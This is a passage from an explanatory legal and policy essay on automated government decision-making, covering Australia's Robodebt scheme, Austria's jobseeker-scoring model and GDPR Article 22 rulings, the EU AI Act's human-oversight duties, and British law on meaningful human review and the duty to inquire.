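Dana has received exactly the benefits she was legally entitled to, yet the system claims back nine-tenths of them. The arithmetic is right, and the result would be correct for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. But many people claim benefits because their work is irregular or has just ended, so the method was least reliable for the people the government applied it to.

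Before Robodebt, officials used averaging mainly as a last resort. When tax and benefit records did not match, an officer investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. Robodebt automated the work from finding the mismatch to calculating the debt, and averaging became the usual method. The Royal Commission into the scheme later concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

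An officer who only checked the division by 26 would have approved Dana's debt. A duty to inquire would have required the officer to look into her actual earnings, and the officer would then have found that she had no payslips for the months on benefit because she had no work.

The scheme made recipients carry out that inquiry themselves, although in principle the government had to establish that a person owed it money. Dana would receive a letter about a discrepancy, which she would have to explain online. If she did not reply, or no longer had payslips from several years earlier, the system used the average. In effect, she had to disprove a debt for which the government had no proper evidence. UTS (2023), a university in Sydney, notes that the debt letters did not explain the basis of the claim, so people could not tell whether it was wrong. At the peak in 2017, the agency issued 20,000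 notices a week, according to *Robodebt*, a page published by the Australian Greens, a political party.

### Lawsuits, refunds and a Royal Commission

People could appeal, but a successful appeal corrected only the debt being appealed. Terry Carney, a scholar of welfare law who sat on the federal Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in court, where a judge might have publicly ruled against the whole scheme, and it kept using averages in other cases.

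The scheme ended through litigation in the Federal Court. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that the averaged figures could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the alleged debt. The objection was to the evidence, not to the absence of a mental process. A caseworker's signature would not have made the debt valid, because the caseworker would have relied on the same inadequate average.

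In June 2021, in the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Under the settlement he approved, the government paid $112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds and the cancelled debts. That would be less than $300 each, before legal costs, if divided equally among the people who had paid. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

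The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported on 7 July 2023. It heard 115 witnesses and described the scheme as "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal", according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful without a change to the statute. Early estimates suggested the scheme would save $1.5 billion, but according to the Australian Greens' page, the Commission put its net cost to the government at $565 million.

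No official had concluded that Dana owed $5,850, but many people were responsible for the scheme. They had proposed it, approved it, received warnings about it and kept it running. In its response to the report, the Australian Government placed ultimate responsibility on ministers of the previous government, but acknowledged serious failings in the public service and in the institutions that should have stopped the scheme. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those who had left the service could no longer be sanctioned.

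The Royal Commission made two recommendations about automation. In the first, 17.1, it asked the government to consider legislating a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. People would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts would be able to examine the rules and algorithms. In the second, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Carney's tribunal rulings show why both are needed, because review can correct the debts of people who appeal, but finding the error in the formula takes somebody with the power to examine the whole system.

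According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission also criticised the system as "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them. Caseworkers applying a bad method by hand might have noticed that casual workers kept bringing in payslips that disproved their debts, but the software would keep applying the same method regardless.

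### Statutes that make the output official

Australian parliaments can resolve the question in *Pintarich* with a deeming provision, which makes a computer's output count in law as the decision of an official or an agency. Kerr's example was section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which covers decisions by the agency that registers business names. If the agency's program rejects a name, the agency has legally rejected it, and nobody needs to prove that an officer considered it.

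This gives people something definite to rely on or appeal against, and it stops an agency from disowning an automated decision merely because no human reached a conclusion. But it might not have helped Pintarich, because such provisions apply to decisions that an agency has arranged for a program to make, and the tax office had arranged only for its template to write letters. The judges cited no provision that allowed a program to waive interest. To protect people in his position, a legislature would need a broader rule requiring agencies to honour an official-looking letter if the recipient has reasonably relied on it.

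When a deeming provision treats a program's decision as an official's, the decision must still meet the ordinary legal requirements. An agency cannot make an unsupported debt valid just by attributing it to an official. The provision also does not by itself settle whether a program with fixed thresholds can properly exercise discretion.

Robodebt shows that a deeming provision does little beyond attributing a decision to someone. Before the scheme began, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 already allowed the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then counted as the department head's own. It did not require the department head to know how the program calculated income, or anyone to look at Dana's work history. Deeming may even weaken the position of someone in her situation, who can no longer argue that nobody decided her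 case.

With a deeming provision, Dana knows whom to sue, but nobody has a reason to prevent the error unless the legislature also attaches duties to the provision. It could require the agency to name the people who wrote and tested the rules, as Finland does, and to show that its evidence can support the result. If the law had also required the agency to suspend a rule after repeated successful appeals, Carney's rulings in 2017 could have protected people who never appealed.

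### The reform in late 2026

Three years after the Royal Commission reported, the federal government was still developing the framework the Commission had recommended. Australian Public Law's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the government had agreed to recommendation 17.1 in principle. A public consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025 and drew 41 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Contributors wanted clear explanations, checks before an agency starts using a system, and ways for people to intervene and correct decisions. Only 20 people answered the accompanying survey, and 85 per cent of them thought it very important that a human can fix an error.

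On 20 July 2026, in its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, the Australian Government again promised a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, to be led by the Attorney-General. The announcement contained no draft rules or deadline. Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, called it a renewed commitment to something the Royal Commission had recommended in July 2023. The government appears not to have introduced a bill by early December.

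Parliament has a private member's bill before it, introduced by Kate Chaney, an independent MP, on 7 September 2026. According to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, the bill would bar agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with exceptions. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, explain automated decisions to the people affected and ensure that humans can override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, audit systems. It has not come to a recorded vote, and private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support.

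A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when amendments to the Privacy Act will require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. Someone in Dana's position could learn from such a policy that the welfare agency uses software to calculate debts, but not whether the software had used an average in her case.

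The government also has a policy on AI in its own agencies, updated in December 2025, with mandatory rules on impact assessments and accountable officials. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) points out that the policy does not cover non-AI tools, which make up most automated decision-making in government. Robodebt used only division and subtraction, so the policy would not have applied to it. Italy's Law 132 does not cover non-AI tools either.

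Recent changes in care services show the possible effects of this omission. Drawing on media reports, Chaney describes a tool that calculates support packages for older people and a similar one planned for the National Disability Insurance Scheme. A human assessor meets the person and enters a clinical assessment, and the program then determines the support. Neither the assessor nor an internal reviewer can override the result. A reviewer can only reassess the person and run the new answers through the same program. In the disability scheme, even an appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal could lead only to another assessment and calculation.

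Unlike many people with a Robodebt debt, a person in this system meets a professional who considers her circumstances. But if the program gives too little weight to her inability to get out of bed alone, the assessor may know that the package is wrong and have no power to change it. A deeming provision would make the package the agency's decision without giving the assessor any more power. Chaney would require a human to check high-risk decisions and would allow that person to change them. She also wants an external reviewer to be able to make the decision again by hand.

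These safeguards need people with time to use them. Janina Boughey observes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that large language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints-handling bodies. A framework that relies on appeals and the Ombudsman would give these kinds of institutions more work. Unless the government also pays for more staff, they would face the same choice between delay and haste as Rosa's migration office.

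## Austria's jobseeker scores: when a recommendation becomes the decision

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), built a model to predict how likely jobseekers were to find work. Under AMS rules, the model made a recommendation and the counsellor decided. Counsellors could overrule the model, unlike the assessors in Australia's care services. The data protection authority and the courts then argued for five years over whether the recommendation could still count as a decision.

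### Three groups of jobseekers

AMS began developing the model, the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), in 2016. It ran a pilot from the end of 2018 and planned to make counsellors use the system from 1 January 2021. AMAS relied on regression, a statistical method that estimates from past cases how strongly each characteristic goes with an outcome. The leading judgment on the system, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), lists ten inputs: age group, gender, country group, education, health impairment, care responsibilities, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the person's case at AMS. (The Verwaltungsgerichtshof is Austria's highest administrative court.)

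The developers' 2018 documentation describes a short-term and a long-term prediction, each with a cut-off. The account of the support for each group comes from *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a report on the trade news site PPC Land.

| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least 66 per cent for 90 days of work within 7 months | Mainly rapid placement in a job |
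| Medium | Everyone else | Intensive support, with all services available |
| Low | Under 25 per cent for 180 days of work within 24 months | 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but no expensive specialised training |

AMS planned to spend the most on the medium group, because it thought the money would make the most difference there. It expected people with good prospects to find work anyway, and thought people with poor prospects might not find work even after an expensive course.

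Suppose Eva, a 44-year-old jobseeker with two children, wants to train as a nurse. A regression model of this kind adds up a weight for each characteristic to get a total *z*, then converts *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*). If a man with Eva's age, schooling and work history has a total of −1.0, his long-term chance is 27 per cent and he is in the medium group. AMAS rated women lower than men, and it counted care responsibilities against women only, because the developers found no such effect for men. If the model subtracts 0.15 for being a woman and another 0.15 for the children (both weights are invented), Eva's total is −1.3 and her chance is 21 per cent. She falls into the low group and loses access to the nursing course.

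The 21 per cent may be a good forecast, since employers may well be slower to hire mothers. But AMS would have used it to allocate training, so Eva's disadvantage in the labour market would have become a reason to offer her less help.

The model also used little information about her. It classed education only as compulsory schooling, apprenticeship or school-leaving diploma, so it would not reflect two years of nursing school abroad. It took no account of motivation, debts, addiction or housing. In an answer published by the Austrian Parliament, a minister gave the ability to help oneself as an example of something only counsellors could judge.

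AMS therefore made the score a starting point for a conversation. Its federal guideline told counsellors to discuss the client's prospects with her, record any disagreement in the agreement on her support, and make the final choice of group themselves. AMS's *AMAS ganz kurz*, a short guide for staff, taught counsellors to distinguish the prospects "calculated by the computer" from those "set by the counsellor". It also asked them to focus on the client's opportunities and avoid talking about groups and percentages. That is decent advice for talking to someone who has lost her job, but Eva can hardly dispute her percentage if her counsellor doesn't mention it.

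### The ban of 2020

On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the employment service, AMS, from using the system as of 1 January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority objected that the AMS statute described the service's tasks only in general terms. It considered that profiling produced new information about people and that the statute had to provide for this expressly.

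The authority also found a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on automated decisions from which Italy's Council of State derived non-exclusivity. It acknowledged that internal guidelines left the final decision to counsellors, but jobseekers could not enforce those guidelines, and nobody outside AMS could review whether staff followed them. Some counsellors might just adopt the score, particularly since AMS had shortened consultations.

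AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on 18 December 2020. The court read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and found that it did not apply because the instructions clearly gave the decision to counsellors. If counsellors routinely adopted the scores, that would raise a separate question of whether AMS was preventing misuse of its system, which the court declined to examine.

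That separation is hard to accept, because AMS both told counsellors to think independently and set the length of their appointments. If Eva's counsellor has ten minutes for her, that limit is part of how the system works, much as Karl's target of forty files a day is part of how Rosa's migration office decides on residence permits.

The court win helped AMS little. The ban had also covered storing the data, so AMS had deleted nearly everything in autumn 2020, including development work worth about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The data protection authority still appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof.

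### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 closely follows a provision in a 1995 directive. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, says that behind it is the worry that human dignity will be lost and that the people who are supposed to decide will abdicate their responsibility. Article 22 applies only if three conditions are all met.

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies only to a decision about an individual. The regulation does not define "decision", but courts read the word to include measures that fall short of a formal ruling. Assigning Eva to a group may well be a decision about her, whereas a forecast that unemployment in Graz will rise is not.

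The decision must be based *solely* on automated processing, which includes profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health, reliability or performance at work. Most disputes are about the word "solely", because authorities nearly always have a person sign the decision.

The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. European data protection authorities interpret legal effects as changes to someone's rights, legal status or position under a contract. Refusing Maria unemployment benefit has such an effect. Eva has no legal right to a particular course, so losing it doesn't change her entitlements, but it could deprive her of a career and would arguably be significant enough.

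A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employment office can rarely rely on consent, because people who depend on the office for support are not really free to refuse. In practice, a public authority needs legislation that authorises the decision.

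That legislation must contain suitable safeguards. Where a decision rests on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 22(4), a decision may use sensitive data, such as Eva's health record, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases also require safeguards.

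Article 22 is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, so lawyers long disagreed about whether people had to invoke it. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, writes that the EU Court of Justice ended the debate in its SCHUFA judgment by treating the article as a prohibition in principle. An automated decision can therefore be unlawful even if Eva doesn't object to it or know about it.

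### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells it to banks. In case C-634/21, which the Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023, SCHUFA had calculated the score and a bank had decided on the loan. A German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with a low score, and it asked whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

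A narrow reading of Article 22 would have left nobody responsible. The agency could say it had only prepared a decision, and the bank could say an employee had made it. The applicant would also have been unable to get an explanation, because the bank didn't know the formula and the agency, which did, hadn't made the decision.

The court closed this gap by holding that the score is itself the decision if the third party "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. That decision is based "solely" on automated processing, since no human takes part in the calculation. The court also held that national legislation allowing such decisions must give people at least the same three rights that Article 22(3) guarantees for decisions based on a contract or consent.

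The result in SCHUFA makes sense, although calling a probability a decision is somewhat artificial, since nobody is refused anything until someone acts on a figure of 21 per cent. A court must now ask how far the score determined what that person did, not just whether a person acted last.

### The same test for an employment office

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and gave its own two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. Unlike the credit agency, AMS both calculated the scores and used them, so a jobseeker who wanted an explanation would have had only one organisation to ask. That difference could have mattered, but the court still applied the SCHUFA test. It observed that the bank in SCHUFA had also made the final decision, and that a separation between score and decision that may be purely formal does not take the score outside Article 22. This seems right, because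 otherwise an authority could escape the rule by calculating the scores itself.

The court then distinguished between a decision that rests *exclusively* on a score and one for which the score is *decisive*. Training and instructions might show that counsellors did not rely on the score alone, but they did not rule out that it was decisive. Eva's counsellor may read her file, talk to her for twenty minutes and still choose the low group because the screen shows 21 per cent. Under the 2020 ruling, the counsellor has decided Eva's case, but under the 2023 judgment the score itself may count as the decision.

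The Verwaltungsgerichtshof could not tell whether AMS counsellors worked like this, because the lower court had made no findings on which other factors counted, how much they counted or how staff were supposed to use the score. It therefore set the ruling aside and sent the case back for an oral hearing. It added that the employment service's statute plainly contained no provision authorising the model as an automated decision, but left open whether some other legal basis might authorise it.

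The court sided with AMS on the data protection authority's other objection. It held that the statute described AMS's tasks clearly enough to justify processing the data, including health data, even though it did not mention the model. The court also held that job counselling is not an exercise of official power, because AMS cannot force anyone to follow a support plan and nobody has a right to a particular measure. Austria's stricter rule for authorities that exercise such power therefore did not apply.

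Maria can appeal against the refusal of her benefit because it is an administrative decision, but Eva's assignment to a group is only a step in a service, so she has no binding act to appeal against. Article 22 may still protect her, because it depends on the effect on the person, not on the legal form of the office's action. Data protection law thus gives jobseekers like her some of the protection one would expect from administrative law.

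The test also affects authorities elsewhere. If a German office scores applicants for a discretionary grant and its officials nearly always follow the score, the office may be making automated decisions in the sense of Article 22 that § 35a does not cover. In Italy, the exception for mere support tools cannot cover a system if officials draw strongly on its output, at least where Article 22 applies. Austria's 2026 rules on fully automated procedures may not cover a system like AMAS, because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof placed counselling outside official decision-making.

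### What would show that counsellors decide

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again, this time with findings on how counsellors were to use the model. PPC Land quotes its conclusion that their involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". The evidence was considerable:

- A personal interview came before every assessment.
- Training taught counsellors to look for what the model left out, such as debts, housing and the details of a person's qualifications.
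- They could open an explanation of why the model had chosen a group.
- Each regional office had someone who could check a score that looked implausible.
- When a counsellor corrected a score, the system could not overwrite the correction.
- AMS monitored the corrections so that it could step in if counsellors routinely accepted the computer's result.
- Each office had an ombudsperson for complaints.

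The court said counsellors were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated score in individual cases. Slides by the German centre NEGZ call the score a second opinion.

These measures nearly meet Ragone's conditions for a really human decision, especially that the official understands the system and can depart from it. The monitoring is the most useful measure because it checks whether the others work, but most offices that rely on a human signature have no comparable monitoring.

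Nearly all of this evidence, though, concerns what AMS told counsellors to do. The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation. The court answered that there were "no indications" that counsellors would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. There could hardly be many such indications, since AMS had never made the system compulsory and had deleted its data five years earlier. SCHUFA restates the GDPR's rule that whoever processes personal data must be able to show that the processing complies with the regulation's principles. Under that rule, a lack of indications should count only slightly in AMS's favour.

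The ban had stopped AMS before it could collect better evidence, and the court had to judge a plan. The ruling is reasonable as permission to start using the system, but much weaker as proof that counsellors would still decide for themselves after three years of full schedules.

AMS could have tested this at modest cost by asking counsellors to record their own choice of group for a sample of clients before they saw the score. Suppose their choices matched the computer's in 70 cases out of 100 before they saw the score, and in 95 out of 100 comparable cases afterwards. The score would then have changed the group for about 25 people in every 100. The number of corrections alone is harder to interpret, because a counsellor may rightly leave a good score unchanged. It would also help to know whether offices allocated training money according to the group the counsellor had set. If an office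 planned its budget by the computer's groups, a correction might move Eva into the medium group without getting her a place on the course.

The court did not allow an ordinary appeal. The data protection authority could still lodge an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a record kept by the EU agency for living and working conditions. The 2025 ruling is the latest that can be documented. Eurofound describes it as supporting the tool's continued use, but the project had already ended. VOL.AT reported that Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, told the press that the service would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

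### Decisions that are neither automated nor human

The Austrian dispute took so long partly because Article 22 allows only two outcomes. The whole arrangement is unlawful without legislation if the score is decisive, but Article 22 requires nothing if the score is merely important. Allhutter and Mager (2021), in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?*, call the model "semi-automated" profiling, which describes it well but is not a category in the GDPR.

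Palmiotto argues that the law's categories don't cover most real systems, because authorities mainly use software to assist officials rather than replace them. One of her examples is a tool that the British Home Office began using in 2015 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials examined applicants at the higher levels more closely. When two organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

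SCHUFA meets part of this criticism, since an authority can no longer rely on the mere fact that a person made the final decision. But the ruling might not cover the visa tool. Suppose officials refuse 5 per cent of applicants at the lowest risk level and 40 per cent at the highest. The banks followed the score in almost all cases, whereas these officials still grant most visas at the highest level. Yet applicants at that level are eight times as likely to be refused as those at the lowest. Some of the difference may reflect real risk, and some may arise because officials find more faults in files that they examine more closely. A test based on whether the score decides the outcome is badly suited to a score that influences how closely officials examine a file in the first place.

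Palmiotto also points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk assessment that made no decisions contributed to fraud accusations that drove thousands of families into debt. She proposes adding a taxonomy of automated systems to the existing rules, so that a court would ask which part of the procedure a system has taken over and which fundamental rights this affects.

Her criticism is right about the scope of Article 22, but other rules do cover hybrid decisions. The GDPR's general rules on lawful, fair and accurate processing apply to every score, as do non-discrimination law and the duties of good administration. (Where a border authority uses a tool for law enforcement, a directive parallel to the GDPR applies, with weaker rights to information.) These rules do not specify how much an official must do before following a recommendation, which is what Eva would want to know.

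The sharp line also gives an authority without a statute a reason to add just enough human involvement to keep a score from being "decisive", and Article 22 gives it no reason to add more. At AMS, this pressure led to training, explanations and monitoring that might never have existed otherwise. An office with less money might only add a sentence to its manual. A graded rule would be better, with some duties for every score that influences a decision and more as that influence grows.

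### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's main duties, by contrast, depend on what an authority uses a system for, and they apply whether the system decides or only assists. Point 5(a) of Annex III lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

A model like AMAS would probably be on that list. Job support is a service, and point 5(a) covers services as well as cash benefits. The Act's preamble also mentions social services that protect people who have lost their jobs. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that only perform a preparatory task, as an advisory tool might, but it does not exempt systems that profile people. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had no doubt that AMAS profiled people.

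It is less clear whether an old regression model counts as AI. Its weights come from data rather than a programmer, which suggests that it does, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines leave room to exclude simple statistical predictions. Article 22 of the GDPR has the advantage of applying whether or not a system counts as AI.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the organisation that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. AMS's explanations of each group and its protection of counsellors' corrections are the sort of features this requires.

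Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. "Support" can reasonably be read to include time, which would cover the data protection authority's complaint about shortened consultations. The deployer must also tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, which is short given that the Austrian case lasted five years. Under Article 27, public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system.

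Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of an Annex III system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", Eva could use it even if her counsellor had thought hard about her case. By contrast, the GDPR's right to an explanation, which the Court of Justice developed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, depends on the decision being automated.

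These rules would cover much of what Article 22 leaves open, but they do not replace it, because the AI Act regulates the conditions under which people work with a system, while Article 22 concerns what determines the result. An office can comply with Articles 14 and 26 by appointing a trained official with an override button and enough time, and she may still follow the score in almost every case. The score would then be decisive under SCHUFA, and the office would need legislation despite its good oversight.

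### Which rules apply in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for Annex III systems were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a fixed new date of 2 December 2027. The postponement depended on the amendment entering into force before 2 August 2026. The table assumes that it did, as both institutions intended.

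| Provision | Main duty or right | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with significant effects, subject to exceptions | Applies, in its original wording |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Ban on certain practices, including some social scoring | Applies since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design that allows effective oversight | Postponed to December 2027 |
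| AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 | Competent overseers, notice to people affected, assessment of effects on rights | Postponed to December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system | Uncertain |

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is outside the chapter whose duties the Commission proposed to postpone, so it could have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. An authority that refuses an explanation before December 2027 can therefore argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. A jobseeker could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

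Systems already in use when the duties begin may have even longer. Under the Act as adopted, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make those systems comply, unless they significantly change the design before then. An authority that starts using a scoring model in 2027 could run it for more than two years before it had to comply with Article 14.

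The Commission proposed amending Article 22 in a separate package, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025. The amendment would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement of when they are allowed. It would also make clear that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Austria's Datenschutzbehörde (2025), which had banned the jobseeker model, expected the negotiations to take two to three years, which would put the change in late 2027 at the earliest.

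The new wording could matter a good deal for companies but would change little for public authorities, which would still need legislation with safeguards before automating a significant decision. The proposal also keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide how strongly a counsellor may draw on a score.

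## The United Kingdom: what an official must know before signing

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as its own law after Brexit but has since replaced Article 22, which the EU is still negotiating over. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has generally let organisations, including public authorities, leave significant decisions to software if they give the person affected certain safeguards. Those safeguards no longer apply once an official is meaningfully involved. If a system recommends a refusal and an official signs it after some real thought, the applicant has to rely mainly on general administrative law. Under that law, judges have worked out since the 1970s how much a decision-maker must find out before deciding.

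### Decisions without a person

A decision is significant under the 2025 Act if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, much as in the EU. It is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If a decision is both, the authority must tell the person about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act's wording apparently allows the authority to do all of this after it has decided.

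The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. Software may make a decision alone using such data only on one of two grounds. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision. The second is that there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If a British office ran the rent subsidy, it could let a program refuse the tenant with flood damage, but it would need one of these grounds to let the program refuse Nadia, whose claim depends on her dialysis.

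Officials must consider more than data protection law. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, says that an authority must first ask whether it has the legal power to decide by machine at all. A statute that gives a decision to a minister or a named official does not necessarily allow software to make it, and Parliament will often not have considered the possibility.

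### What counts as meaningful

The Act gives little guidance on what counts as "meaningful" involvement. Anyone assessing a person's involvement must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers may also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring certain kinds of involvement sufficient or insufficient.

Under the separate rules for the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. Parliament chose a different test for everyone else, which also suggests that a mere opportunity is not enough for a benefits office. In Italy, the word "able" left it unclear whether an opportunity was enough.

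The fullest official account is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. It lists five things that the person involved should do or have:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
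- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects this human review in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody looks at the decisions in between. The review must come before the authority applies the decision to the person, and neither designing the system nor typing in the data counts as review. The authority should also record how the human took part. Such a record would help someone like Rosa, who could not find out whether Karl had opened her file.

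One passage in the draft could narrow the safeguards considerably. The ICO does not consider a system to be making a decision when it only applies a simple rule already set by a human, such as a shop's rule on which payment cards it accepts. An authority might argue that a program that counts insured months, like the one in Maria's case, does the same. That argument would be weak, since the program evaluates her personal records and the ICO itself lists refusing a benefit as a legal effect. The final guidance should still rule it out, because simple rules produced Robodebt.

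The guidance was still a draft in July 2026. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), it will inform a statutory code of practice. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare this code. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

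Parliament's human rights committee wants more than guidance. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the existing law "patchy and confused" and asks for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. In the committee's view, a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that the system's output has not simply shaped. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. (Tom Crick is a government department's chief scientific adviser, writing in a personal capacity.)

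Like Article 22 in the EU, the British rule gives an authority a reason to add just enough human involvement to escape its duties.

### Signing someone else's decision

Administrative law has an older rule against rubber-stamping, under which a person given a decision by statute may not simply hand it to someone else. Sales cites a case in which the Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. Taking advice is lawful as long as the adviser does not dictate the result. Sales would extend this to software, so that an official may use a system if she can show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. On that view, an official who signs refusals without reading them triggers the data protection safeguards and may also make the refusals unlawful.

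Under the *Carltona* doctrine, named after a 1943 case, a minister's officials can decide in the minister's name. British courts developed the doctrine in the 1940s, when ministers could no longer make every decision in their departments themselves. It is uncertain how well it will apply to software. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, Butler (2025) argues that a rule meant to keep discretion and political accountability with the proper decision-maker now permits a great deal of delegation, and that it faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithms.

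Another limit of the rule is that it concerns only who made the decision, and better doctrine on delegation would not change that. An official who reads the whole file, thinks hard and then gives great weight to a worthless score has still made the decision herself.

### The duty to inquire

A different duty covers the quality of the official's information. It is named after Tameside, a council near Manchester that had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new majority decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the next school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council could not select the pupils in time, judged its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

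The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister in 1976. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) sets out the two questions that Lord Diplock considered: whether the minister had asked himself the correct question, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The correct question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether the selection would be satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

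Later courts limited this duty. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a group that included distant relatives of Richard III objected that the justice secretary had not consulted widely enough about where to rebury the king. The High Court held that the authority itself primarily decides what inquiries to make and how far to take them. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. Even if another inquiry would have been sensible, the challenge fails unless the missing information was so central that deciding without it was irrational.

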